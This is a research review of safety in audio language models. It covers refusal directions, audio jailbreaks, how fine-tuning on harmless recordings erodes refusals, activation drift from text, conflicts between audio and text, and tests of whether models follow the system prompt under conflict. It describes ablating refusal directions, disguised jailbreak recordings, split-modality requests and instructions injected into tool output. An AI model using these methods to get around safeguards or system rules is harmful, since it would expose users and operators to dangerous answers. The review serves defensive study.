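| Model | Harmful requests refused beforehand | Margin beforehand | Largest reported change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
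|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The Qwen row is for layer 16, which Foo and Lee use to represent the whole band of layers, although layer 17 had a larger effect. Audio Flamingo 3's change isn't comparable with the others because the researchers computed and tested its direction on the same 41 refused prompts. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral both refused too few harmful requests to meet the 70% threshold.

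In all five models, the language model's middle or later layers mattered far more than the tested directions at the audio interface. Ultravox lost slightly more refusal margin than Qwen2.5-Omni, yet only a tenth of Ultravox's refusals turned into harmful written answers. The starting margins may explain why. Subtracting the changes from them leaves Ultravox with about 5.4 and DeSTA2.5 with about 2.2, both still favoring refusal, but puts Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral below zero. This is only a rough calculation because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs.

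Even in Qwen2.5-Omni, the margin does not always predict how the full answer is judged. Its sign matched that judgement in 81% of 180 cases, but in only 70% of the cases where the researchers had removed the direction and left the margin near zero.

### Readable risk and weak refusal

Foo and Lee could already separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, even though removing the direction there barely changed the margin. The AUROC was at least 0.997. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Evidently, a layer can contain information about harm before refusal depends on that layer alone.

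(Depends on it alone, because removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Later layers may repair the damage when only one layer loses its direction. Layer 15 has a large effect by itself, though, so this experiment can't settle the point.)

Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, looked for the same separation in cases where safety had failed. They took harmful recordings that had drawn unsafe answers and harmless recordings that had drawn safe ones. At each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two groups by their activations. They also estimated each layer's tendency to refuse by converting its activations into word probabilities and summing the probabilities of words that begin a refusal.

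In Qwen2-Audio, the probes separated the two groups increasingly well in the middle and later layers, while the tendency to refuse stayed near zero throughout. The researchers call this the risk-to-refusal gap and report a similar pattern in five other models: Gemma 4 E4B, Phi-4, VITA-1.5, Ultravox v0.5 and Voxtral Small. According to them, these jailbreaks succeed because the model detects the risk but doesn't turn that detection into a refusal.

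Liao and colleagues picked harmful inputs that the model had failed to refuse, so a low tendency to refuse was close to guaranteed. The more informative finding is that risk remained readable inside the model in those failures. But Foo and Lee's layer-8 result shows that a probe can read information the model makes little use of. The harmful recordings came from jailbreak collections that disguise requests through wording, altered sound or several speakers, so a probe might also score well by detecting the disguise.

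Some evidence counts against that last worry. AEGIS, the defence Liao and colleagues built on the diagnosis, uses a middle-layer risk score to strengthen refusal in later layers, and it still worked on collections of attacks left out of its training. A detector that had learned only one kind of disguise should have done worse. I therefore read the gap as a plausible diagnosis for jailbroken speech, where Liao and colleagues looked for it, but not as a description of how these models handle ordinary spoken requests.

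### Fine-tuning on harmless recordings

Companies often adapt an open model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on their own examples. The bank might use recordings of routine customer calls. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) show in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* that such training can weaken a model's refusals even when every recording is harmless.

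Researchers fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on collections of spoken questions, mostly about facts or school and university subjects. The audio encoders stayed frozen, so only the language model's behaviour could change. In some runs the researchers chose recordings at random, and in others they kept the ones that an encoder placed closest to harmful requests. A recording close to a harmful request needn't sound suspicious to a person. For example, one encoder placed a question about the date of the polio vaccine next to a request for hacking instructions.

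Before fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.62% of 520 spoken AdvBench requests. After training on a quarter of one collection of multiple-choice questions, selected for closeness, the rate rose to 71.15%. The highest rate, 87.12%, came after training on a different collection. The increase wasn't just a general breakdown of the model, since its score on a reasoning test fell only about 5 percentage points after a similar run.

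The damage can be severe, but these numbers are a poor guide to how much a typical company should expect. The model that gave harmful answers to 71.15% of AdvBench requests did so for 15.34% of a second set, SafetyBench, up from 14.16%. Adding café noise to the training recordings from the worst condition cut the share of harmful AdvBench answers from 87.12% to 0.96%. With randomly selected factual questions, the figure was 5.38% for a quarter of them, 2.88% for half and 32.69% for three quarters. Kimi-Audio changed most, perhaps partly because it was trained for more passes than the other two models and at ten times Audio Flamingo 3's learning rate.

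To find out whether the sound itself did the damage, Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on transcripts of the same recordings. The table gives the share of spoken AdvBench requests answered harmfully, using the quarter of the factual questions whose wording was closest to harmful requests:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After audio fine-tuning | After text fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
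| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 87.12% | not tested |

Fine-tuning on audio made Audio Flamingo 3 less safe, while fine-tuning on text made it safer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, text fine-tuning reduced safety more than audio fine-tuning did in most conditions. Kimi-Audio's public training code doesn't accept text alone, so we can't tell from this study whether its safety losses are related to audio.

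Roh and colleagues then measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along a refusal direction. Unlike Foo and Lee, they computed this direction as the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused minus the average for harmful requests that it answered. In Audio Flamingo 3, the measurement at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after the audio fine-tuning in the table, and to 8 after training on more of the recordings. Text fine-tuning on the same quarter of the data barely reduced it.

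The measurements for Qwen2.5-Omni are much weaker evidence. The original model had complied with only one of the 520 requests, so one side of the comparison used to find its refusal direction is a single prompt. In the condition shown in the table, the refusal signal fell from about 310 to 42 after text and to 37 after audio. These results are nearly the same, although the researchers describe text as suppressing refusal more deeply than audio in this model.

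Their broader conclusion, that the fine-tuned model still detects harm but stops refusing, resembles that of Liao and colleagues. The frozen encoder gives the language model the same sound information as before, but fine-tuning changed the language model, so it may no longer register the request as harmful. Better support comes from a test in which a short written system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought harmful AdvBench answers back to nearly zero, so the ability to refuse had survived in some form. However, that test used only harmful requests, so it can't show how well the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

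### Whether speech falls outside the trained region

A common explanation for weak refusals in speech is that developers did the safety training on text, and speech produces activations outside the region that this training covered. Roh and colleagues apply this explanation to Audio Flamingo 3. They argue that its projector compresses audio into a narrow region away from the one where the model learned to refuse, so fine-tuning on audio weakens refusal in that narrow region while fine-tuning on text does not. Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's output to the language model with little change, which would make the speech and text regions overlap and allow fine-tuning on either to weaken refusal.

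The comparison is fairly good because both models were built on the same text model, Qwen2.5-7B. But they also differ in their audio training, so the comparison can't isolate the projector as the cause.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, put the explanation to a more direct test in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni. If it is right, inputs that lie further from text should have weaker refusals, and moving them back should restore refusal. The researchers took pairs of inputs with the same meaning, one written ($x_t$) and one that used other media ($x_o$), and averaged the displacement between their activations:

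$$g_{\text{raw}}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(x_t,\,x_o) \in P} \left( h^{(\ell)}(x_o) - h^{(\ell)}(x_t) \right)$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs and $h^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. They then removed the component of this displacement along the refusal direction. The remainder, $g$, is the drift, which is the movement away from text, excluding any movement towards or away from refusal.

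As drift increased, refused and answered harmful requests became harder to tell apart along the refusal direction, and the attack success rate rose. Subtracting some of the drift generally lowered that rate. Because $g$ is at right angles to the refusal direction, the subtraction doesn't directly push the model towards refusing. The activations still moved towards refusal in later layers, much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones, which fits the idea that information about harm was already present before the subtraction.

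The researchers also built a version that adjusts the amount of correction to each input. On spoken requests from Omni-SafetyBench, it lowered the attack success rate from 56.6% to 8.9% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 57.6% to 14.2% in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and from 20.8% to 8.8% in Qwen3-Omni. Accuracy on a test of audio understanding didn't change by more than a percentage point in any of the three models, so mishearing doesn't explain the drop in attack success.

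This is good evidence that displacement from text can weaken refusal. It is only partly specific to speech, because Guo and colleagues estimated one drift direction from images, video and audio together, and images on their own moved furthest from text. It also does not show that missing safety training caused the displacement. The researchers consider a shortage of multimodal safety examples an incomplete explanation, because the same models reliably refuse the written versions.

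The results for plain speech were different in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a larger relative of one of those models. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned the 520 AdvBench requests into speech, images, video and combinations of these, keeping the words the same, and computed a separate refusal direction for each form. The length of a direction before scaling indicates how strongly the model separates harmful from harmless requests. The audio direction had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the text direction and was 1.007 times as long, so by these measures the two were nearly identical.

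Foo and Lee found a clearly lower similarity of 0.76 between the audio and text directions in the same model. Their harmless prompts covered the same subjects as the harmful ones, which makes the comparison harder, and the two teams may have read different layers. In both results, the audio direction is still much closer to the text direction than one would expect if the model represented speech in a region where it had never learned to refuse.

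Splitting a request between two forms, so that neither part was complete without the other, weakened refusal in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The model refused more than 90% of requests in a single form, but only 83.7% of those split between text and audio. For split requests in general, the refusal signal rose normally until layer 12, then dropped, and recovered only to about 0.7 on a scale where typed harmful requests average 1. Most of the loss was in the signal's strength, and its direction changed less. Adding back a small amount of the text refusal direction raised refusals of the text-and-audio requests to 95.8%, with little effect on harmless ones.

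The result for split requests doesn't show that a written system prompt weakens refusal of ordinary spoken requests. The bank's assistant does process a caller's speech together with a written system prompt, but the caller normally says the whole request aloud.

Bringing speech closer to text is not a complete remedy either, because, as *The Alignment Curse* argues, closer alignment also passes on text's weaknesses.

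### How far the explanation reaches in each family

Audio Flamingo 3 fits the explanation best, because audio fine-tuning weakened its refusals and text fine-tuning on the same material didn't. However, its refusal direction is somewhat unreliable. Roh and colleagues counted 480 of its 520 original answers as refusals because a classifier did not mark them harmful, while Foo and Lee found that it refused only 68% of requests drawn largely from the same list. Some of the 480 answers probably neither refused nor helped.

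Drift is a poor explanation for how Qwen2.5-Omni-7B handles plain speech, because a direction derived from text works almost perfectly on audio and either kind of fine-tuning can damage refusal. This model is weak mainly on split requests. The 3-billion-parameter version may well be different, since its refusals improved a great deal when Guo and colleagues corrected for drift. Qwen3-Omni also benefited from the correction but had less room to improve. VoxSafeBench, which included Qwen3-Omni, found no substantial loss of safety when models heard plain harmful requests instead of reading them, so drift presumably matters for Qwen3-Omni mainly when a request is harder to recognise or comes with pressure.

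MiniCPM-o-4.5 responded to the correction much as the small Qwen model did. Wang, Li and colleagues found that refusals by an older version, MiniCPM-o-2.6, fell to about 50% for some split requests, so this family seems to have trouble with both displacement and combining forms.

Ultravox, DeSTA2.5 and Voxtral depend on the language model's later layers for their refusal margin, but none of the studies measured how far speech representations are from text representations in those layers. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, both built on Llama 3.1, kept most of their refusals when Foo and Lee removed a direction, which suggests that their refusal doesn't depend on that direction alone. DeSTA2.5 receives a transcript alongside the audio, so it can refuse based on the transcript alone.

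For Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4, the internal evidence concerns jailbreaks. Liao and colleagues' probes could identify the risk from both models' activations, which suggests that the models fail more at acting on harm than at detecting it. This does not explain why Qwen2-Audio also did badly in 2024 on spoken questions without a jailbreak.

Kimi-Audio's refusals can collapse after fine-tuning on harmless recordings, but without a text comparison, the collapse is not evidence for or against the explanation. InteractiveOmni appears to be a counterexample to the explanation's simplest form, in which a large gap between speech and text activations is enough to weaken refusals. *The Alignment Curse* estimated a large gap between InteractiveOmni's text and audio activations on jailbreak prompts, yet the model's answers to plain harmful requests scored about equally low for harmfulness when the requests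 were typed (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1) and spoken (0.09).

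## Which source the model believes when audio and text disagree

Most of the refusal tests gave a model one version of a request at a time, either typed or spoken. In a conflict over facts, such as the one about the bank customer's mobile number, the model receives speech and text together. Models tend to follow the text in these conflicts, and some do so more often than not even when prompted to trust the audio. This is evidence against audio generally overpowering text inside these models, since they should then accept what the customer said.

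### The Text Dominance Ratio

Billa built ALME, a collection of 57,602 conflicts between audio and text in eight languages, and tested four models on it. Each conflict pairs a real recording with a transcript in which one detail is wrong. For example, the speaker mentions a man's three daughters, but the number in the transcript is two. The model chooses between two answers to a question about that detail. Billa's prompt includes a warning that the transcript may be incorrect and an instruction to answer from the audio, so the spoken version is always the right answer.

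The Text Dominance Ratio (TDR) is the share of usable answers that follow the transcript:

$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{followed text}}{\text{followed text} + \text{followed audio}}$$

Suppose that in 1,000 trials a model gives the transcript's answer 245 times, the speaker's answer 735 times and an unusable answer 20 times. Its ratio is 245 / (245 + 735), or 25%. The ratio ranges from 0% for a model that always follows the speaker to 100% for one that always follows the transcript.

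When a model has only two choices, misrecognizing the recording can look like favoring the text. Billa therefore also tested the models on the recordings without transcripts. The table lists their error rates on that test beside their ratios. The last column gives the ratio when both sources were written.

| Model | TDR, audio against text | Wrong answers from audio alone | TDR, text against text |
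|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | 17.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | 22.1% | not tested |

Every model followed the transcript far more often than its hearing errors would explain, but the models differed widely. Gemini still followed the audio in about five out of six trials, so "dominance" is a strong word for the transcript's effect on it.

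### What the transcript-only baseline isolates

For the last column, Billa ran each recording through Whisper, a speech recogniser, and gave the model Whisper's transcript instead of the audio. The altered transcript and the warnings about it stayed the same. A model that was simply bad at following instructions about which source to trust would have failed here too. Gemini and GPT-4o almost never did, so they could favour one written source over another. They were much worse at favouring audio over text, and the likely cause is the medium.

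The comparison is slightly uneven because the baseline leaves out 3,855 recordings in which Whisper got the crucial detail wrong, and those were probably harder to understand. But this can't account for the gap, because even if Gemini had followed the text on all of them, its ratio on the remaining recordings would be about 10.6%, more than six times the baseline.

Billa argues that a model can extract the information from the audio but has trouble using it once a written alternative is available. Gemini's results fit this explanation well. It answered 97.2% of questions correctly from the recordings alone and 93.9% from Whisper's transcripts, so poor audio comprehension does not explain its problem. GPT-4o did better with the transcripts, by 96.2% to 92.7%, but had an even wider gap between the two kinds of conflict.

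### Large differences between languages

Testing only in English would understate how often most of these models follow the text when it conflicts with the audio. Gemini's text-following ratio was 8.1% in English, 30.2% in Japanese and 31.8% in Chinese. GPT-4o's rose from 11.3% in English to 42.8% in Chinese. Ultravox also followed the text more in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese than in the five European languages, but Qwen2-Audio showed the opposite pattern, with 69.2% in English and 50.4% in Arabic.

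Weaker speech comprehension may explain part of GPT-4o's increase, since its accuracy on audio alone fell from 96.3% in English to 86.0% in Chinese. Gemini's fell by only 1.5 percentage points, far too little to explain a ratio four times as high. Question quality may also be a cause. Native speakers checked 40 items in each of English, Japanese and Portuguese and judged 90% to 97.5% valid, but nobody ran the same check in Chinese or Arabic.

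Adding "not" to the transcript misled all four models more than any other change. For Gemini, the ratio was 29.2% for added negations and 11.6% for swapped adjectives.

### What different prompts changed

Billa tried four wordings on Gemini, using all 14,369 English and Japanese conflicts:

| How the prompt treated the transcript | TDR |
|---|---|
| It may contain errors (the standard wording) | 19.0% |
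| Somebody has deliberately corrupted it | 3.8% |
| Ignore it completely | 7.9% |
| It may contain errors; transcribe the audio first, then answer | 33.0% |

Describing the transcript as corrupted worked better than ordering the model to ignore it. Billa concludes that lowering a model's trust in the text helps more than telling it to focus on the audio. He recommends that operators who want speech to take priority describe the transcript as corrupted.

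I would be careful with that advice. When there are only two answers and the prompt says the transcript is false, a model can answer correctly without listening by picking the option the transcript doesn't support. Testing Gemini on accurate transcripts labelled as corrupted would show whether it was doing this. An operator who pastes in a customer record also wants the model to use the record when it is right.

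The increase to 33% is harder to interpret. Billa thinks that transcribing first makes the model rely more on written words. But this wording also left out the second warning about errors in the transcript, and the standard answer format had no field for a transcription. The model may have copied the faulty transcript or skipped the transcription.

### Retraining the projector or the language model

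Billa also fine-tuned Ultravox on conflicts in which the audio was right, mixed with an equal number of examples in which the audio and text agreed. In one version, Billa trained only the projector, and in the other, only a small set of weights added to the language model, a method called LoRA. The training conflicts used altered numbers and adjectives, and Billa tested both versions on negations and times.

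| Version of Ultravox | TDR | Correct from audio alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 80.1% |
| Projector trained | 75.9% | 53.8% |
| Language model trained | 25.5% | 56.3% |

Billa attributes the choice between sources mainly to the language model, because training it helped and training the projector hurt. The accuracy results complicate this interpretation, because after projector training Ultravox did little better than chance from audio alone, so relying on the transcript was reasonable.

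The other version was nearly as bad with audio alone, yet it gave the speaker's answer in about three quarters of the conflicts. There are two possible explanations, and neither is quite the same as learning to trust speech. The model may have learned to detect when the two sources disagreed and reject the transcript's option, or it may have struggled with audio alone because every training example came with a transcript.

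### Descriptions of sounds and voices

ALME tests conflicts between spoken and written words. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCR-BENCH, which covers sounds that a transcript would miss. Its 3,000 samples contain questions about everyday sounds, emotions in speech and vocal noises such as coughs. Each recording comes with an accurate description, a false one and an irrelevant one. The model is told only that the description may be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant, and must judge which it is.

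On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen2-Audio answered 87.5% correctly without a written description and 1.5% with a false one. The benchmark's Text Influence Rate, which measures how often the false description turned a right answer wrong, was 98.3%. The published formula divides by all answers, which would cap the rate at 87.5%, so the figure must be a share of the answers that were right at first. Audio Flamingo 2 was affected least, with its accuracy falling from 68.0% to 35.3%.

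These results look much worse than ALME's, but the false descriptions practically state the wrong answer, and the prompts include no instruction to prioritise the audio. When Wang, Deng and colleagues added one, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy with false descriptions rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of conflicting audio and text raised it to 42.1%, but accuracy on vocal noises, which were not part of the fine-tuning, rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%.

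### DEAF's three levels

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence of the words a speaker says from the influence of the text that accompanies the recording, which MCR-BENCH leaves mixed together. The benchmark has 2,756 clips, with questions about the speaker's emotion, the background sound, or the speaker's age and gender, and the correct answer always depends on the sound of the clip.

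At level 1, the spoken words point to the wrong answer, as when a cheerful sentence is spoken in a sad voice, and there is no misleading written text. At level 2, the spoken words fit the sound, but a written prompt describes the sound falsely. Level 3 combines misleading spoken words with a false written prompt. Only levels 2 and 3 therefore test text dominance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at levels 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

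| Model | Emotion | Background sound | Speaker's age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 / 15.9 / 0.1 | 4.3 / 6.2 / 1.3 | 54.7 / 52.2 / 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7 / 1.3 / 0.0 | 4.3 / 10.1 / 1.0 | 37.9 / 30.6 / 23.7 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4 / 1.3 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 2.4 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 0.0 / 3.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6 / 19.2 / 3.4 | 7.9 / 9.1 / 2.3 | 66.4 / 8.2 / 31.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1 / 22.2 / 3.0 | 2.9 / 12.9 / 1.8 | 32.8 / 19.4 / 22.0 |
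| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0 / 25.9 / 0.1 | 14.3 / 29.8 / 7.9 | 71.1 / 47.8 / 32.8 |
| SALMONN | 9.8 / 1.5 / 0.0 | 5.3 / 4.7 / 1.7 | 72.8 / 7.3 / 27.6 |

Random guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time, so scores near zero mean that something consistently led the models to the wrong answer. For GPT-4o-Audio, the cause was clearly the prompt. The model answered 93.6% of questions correctly when given a correct written description of the emotion, and it gave the false answer 99.7% of the time when given both a false description and misleading words. The researchers checked this only for emotion, so its near-zero scores on age and gender could partly reflect a reluctance to guess these traits from a voice.

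Some of the emotion clips are hard for people too. Human listeners had the easier task of choosing from a list, but only 51.7% of their votes on level 1 emotions were correct, compared with 75.0% on background sounds and 100% on age and gender.

### Whether the models registered the sound

Xiong and colleagues conclude that models detect changes in the sound but answer from the text anyway. Their main measure, the Acoustic Robustness Score (ARS), combines accuracy (Acc) with acoustic sensitivity (ASS). A further score, the Environment Discrimination Index (EDI), compares accuracy on easy and hard background sounds:

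$$\text{ARS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Acc} \cdot \text{ASS}}{\text{Acc} + \text{ASS}}, \qquad \text{EDI} = \text{Acc}_{\text{cross}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{within}}$$

In the EDI, "cross" means that the words and the background suggest different kinds of place, such as a kitchen and a busy road. "Within" means that they suggest similar places, such as a kitchen and a laundry room. Qwen3-Omni had the largest EDI at level 1, 10 percentage points, so it retained some rough information about the surroundings.

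The sensitivity half of the ARS is seriously flawed because it can give credit to a model that ignores the voice. It judges each answer as correct, misled or other, and counts how often that verdict changes between audio where the sound fits the words and audio where it doesn't. If a cheerful sentence is spoken first in a happy voice and then in a sad one, a model that ignores the voice answers "happy" both times. The first answer is right and the second is wrong, so the verdict changes and the model counts as sensitive to sound. A perfect listener answers "happy" and then "sad", is right both times, and scores zero for both sensitivity and robustness.

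On age and gender at level 1, DEAF reports 71.1% accuracy and 28.9% sensitivity for Qwen3-Omni, and 72.8% and 27.2% for SALMONN. Each pair adds up to 100%, as it would if sensitivity only counted mistakes. The sensitivity scores are therefore not evidence that the models detected the sound, though the accuracy figures are good evidence that words and prompts pull answers away from it.

Qwen2-Audio's internal representations provide better evidence for detection. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender from the model's encoder with 100% accuracy from layer 13 onwards, and that the projector preserved this information. Yet Qwen2-Audio was the most text-dominant of the models that passed their hearing check. Across their benchmark of emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm, models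 other than SALMONN followed the text in an average of 78% of conflicts.

They then stopped the words being generated from drawing on the false written claim in the model's middle layers. The share of free-form answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. In multiple-choice questions, cutting the direct link between the claim and the answer changed nothing, apparently because information from the claim had already reached the question and answer options. A fix that works in conversation could therefore appear not to work on a multiple-choice benchmark.

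Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, reached a similar view using ALME items they had re-recorded with a synthetic voice. When they disabled the components of Qwen2-Audio that mattered most for processing text, the share of adjective conflicts it answered from the audio rose from 33% to 82%, so the model had evidently retained the spoken detail as well as the written one. The evidence is weaker for their proposed repair, which feeds audio activations from late layers back into earlier ones. They report that it raised audio-following from 35% to 46% on average, but when Banerjee and colleagues tried it on 300 rebuilt ALME conflicts, it helped in 14 and hurt in 12. Banerjee's group used a different synthetic voice, so the method may just be sensitive to its settings.

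### Newer models and the order of the input

ALME's four models are now old, but DEAF includes Gemini 3 Flash, which did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash in most conditions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions more closely may also be easier to mislead with a written prompt. That can't be the whole reason, because Gemini 3 Flash also did worse on emotions and speakers at level 1, which had no such prompt.

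In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni. In one condition, they paired a recording, such as a vehicle passing, with a sentence about something else, such as a squawking bird, and asked the models what the example was mainly about. All ten chose the text more often than the audio. This is a preference rather than an error, because the question didn't say which source to trust.

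The preference isn't a fixed ranking either. When the researchers added a conflicting image, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72% of cases and the text in only 7%. If it always picked one of the three options, it chose the audio in about a fifth of cases, more often than the text. Spoken words can also mislead a model about what it sees. In *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026), models averaged only 33% accuracy when a voice gave a false cause for an event whose real cause was visible on video.

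The order of the audio and text in the prompt affects which source at least one model follows. ALME's prompt puts the recording before the transcript. When Cho and colleagues used that order, Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of conflicts. When they put the text before the audio, it followed the text in 47% to 50%, so its preference for text disappeared. Ultravox favoured the text in both orders.

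### Believing a record and obeying a rule

ALME gives operators a reason not to be reassured by text dominance, even though a system prompt is also text. The models were instructed in writing to answer from the audio, so they broke a written instruction whenever they followed the transcript, which was only data. Qwen2-Audio did so in 63% of trials.

That instruction was in the user's message. ALME's system prompt only set the format of the answer, and all four models gave usable answers at least 98.9% of the time. But the speakers in the recordings gave no instructions, so none of the trials tested whose instructions the models would follow. The usable answers are weak evidence that the models would have kept to the format if a speaker had asked for a different one.

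Billa also leaves the reverse test for later work. In that test, the prompt tells a model to trust the text, and the tester counts how often the model follows the audio anyway. The bank would want that result for its customer records.

These experiments make it less likely that audio carries extra weight in these models regardless of its content. If a caller talks the assistant out of its account-number rule, a more likely explanation is how the model ranks requests, or the fact that her request comes last. A system prompt comes before the caller's speech, and Qwen2-Audio stopped favouring the text when the text came first.

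## Whether spoken instructions outweigh the system prompt

Language models break system prompts for users who type, and in some tests they do so most of the time. So when a caller talks the bank's assistant out of its account-number rule, her voice may have played no part. To show that speech outweighs the system prompt, researchers would have to show that models break the prompt more often for spoken requests than for typed ones.

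Existing audio tests do not measure whether spoken instructions outweigh the system prompt. They show that defensive system prompts usually make spoken attacks less successful, though the size of the effect differs greatly between models. They also show that some models will answer a question spoken in a recording instead of the one their user typed.

### How often typed instructions win

In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 text models on nine tasks with 3,538 examples. Each task had three versions. The first put all the instructions in a single user message. The second split them, without conflict, between a higher-ranked source, such as the system prompt, and a lower-ranked one, such as a user message or the output of a software tool. In the third, the lower-ranked source contradicted the higher-ranked one, which the model was supposed to follow.

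The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models. The first column is for the single message, and the others are for conflicts.

| Model | No conflict | Conflicts, all tasks | System's format rule against the user's | Keeping a password secret | Instruction injected into tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 70.0 | 49.5 | 96.7 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 44.3 | 33.9 | 95.5 | 0 |
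| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 47.8 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 30.7 | 10.8 | 60.1 | 39.0 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 29.4 | 25.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 92.3 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 25.2 | 14.0 |

Most of these models scored only slightly lower when the instructions were divided between sources that agreed. They did worse when the sources contradicted each other, and even the best open model, Qwen-2 72B, scored below 50.

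Whether GPT-4o followed the system prompt depended heavily on what the prompt asked for. In the password task, the system prompt told the model to act as a security system and grant access only to users who gave the right password, and attackers tried to make it reveal its instructions. GPT-4o almost always resisted, but when the system and the user gave conflicting formatting rules, it followed the system's rule only about half the time. LLaMA-3.1 70B did badly on both tasks. The bank's account-number rule is much closer to the password task, so a test based on formatting could make GPT-4o look less reliable for the bank than it is.

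Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, focused on conflicting formatting rules. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. The researchers created 1,200 conflicts by combining 100 writing tasks with six such pairs of rules and putting each rule in the system prompt in turn. They also wrote a longer, more realistic version of every prompt. Six models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the user contradicted the system prompt's rule, the models followed only that rule in an average of 9.6% to 45.8% of replies.

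The remaining replies did not all obey the user, because some satisfied neither rule. Geng and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the system's rule won among replies that satisfied exactly one:

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is the share of replies that followed only the system's rule, and $R_2$ is the share that followed only the user's. If 40 of 100 replies followed only the system's rule, 40 followed only the user's and 20 followed neither, the system's rule would have an obedience rate of 40% but would account for half of the replies that followed exactly one rule.

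Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system's rule raised its obedience to that rule from 47.0% to 63.8% with short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% with longer ones. The models rarely pointed out that the system's and user's rules contradicted each other. GPT-4o did so in 12% of replies. Those replies almost never followed the user's rule, but about half followed neither rule.

Models also tended to follow some rules over others, regardless of which one was in the system prompt. A model that tends to write in English will seem to follow a system prompt that specifies English and to ignore one that specifies French. A comparison of speech with text could mislead in the same way if the system prompt always specified what the model would have done anyway.

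All these models are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones on the instruction hierarchy. The 2025 figures are best taken as a warning that when a model breaks its system prompt after a spoken instruction, this alone does not show that speech was the cause.

### Readiness to refuse and recognition of harm

A system prompt that increases refusals of harmful requests may help the model distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may just make the model more likely to refuse any request.

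Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. They tested 13 text models with system prompts that emphasised eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each kind of prompt had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with added instructions for when the model was unsure.

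Write $H$ for the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ for the share of harmless ones that it refuses. The two measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A higher $d'$ means that refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests more sharply. A lower $c$ means that the model is readier to refuse both.

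The system prompt mainly changed $c$, which averaged 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing. All 13 models had a lower $c$ with the prompts that emphasised refusing. The kind of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in $c$ not explained by the other factors, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in $d'$. More explicit prompts also made models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably improve $d'$, which stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

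With $d'$ fixed at 2.4, lowering $c$ from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise the refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from about 4% to 7% for harmless ones. An operator might well accept that trade, but the prompt would not have made the model any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

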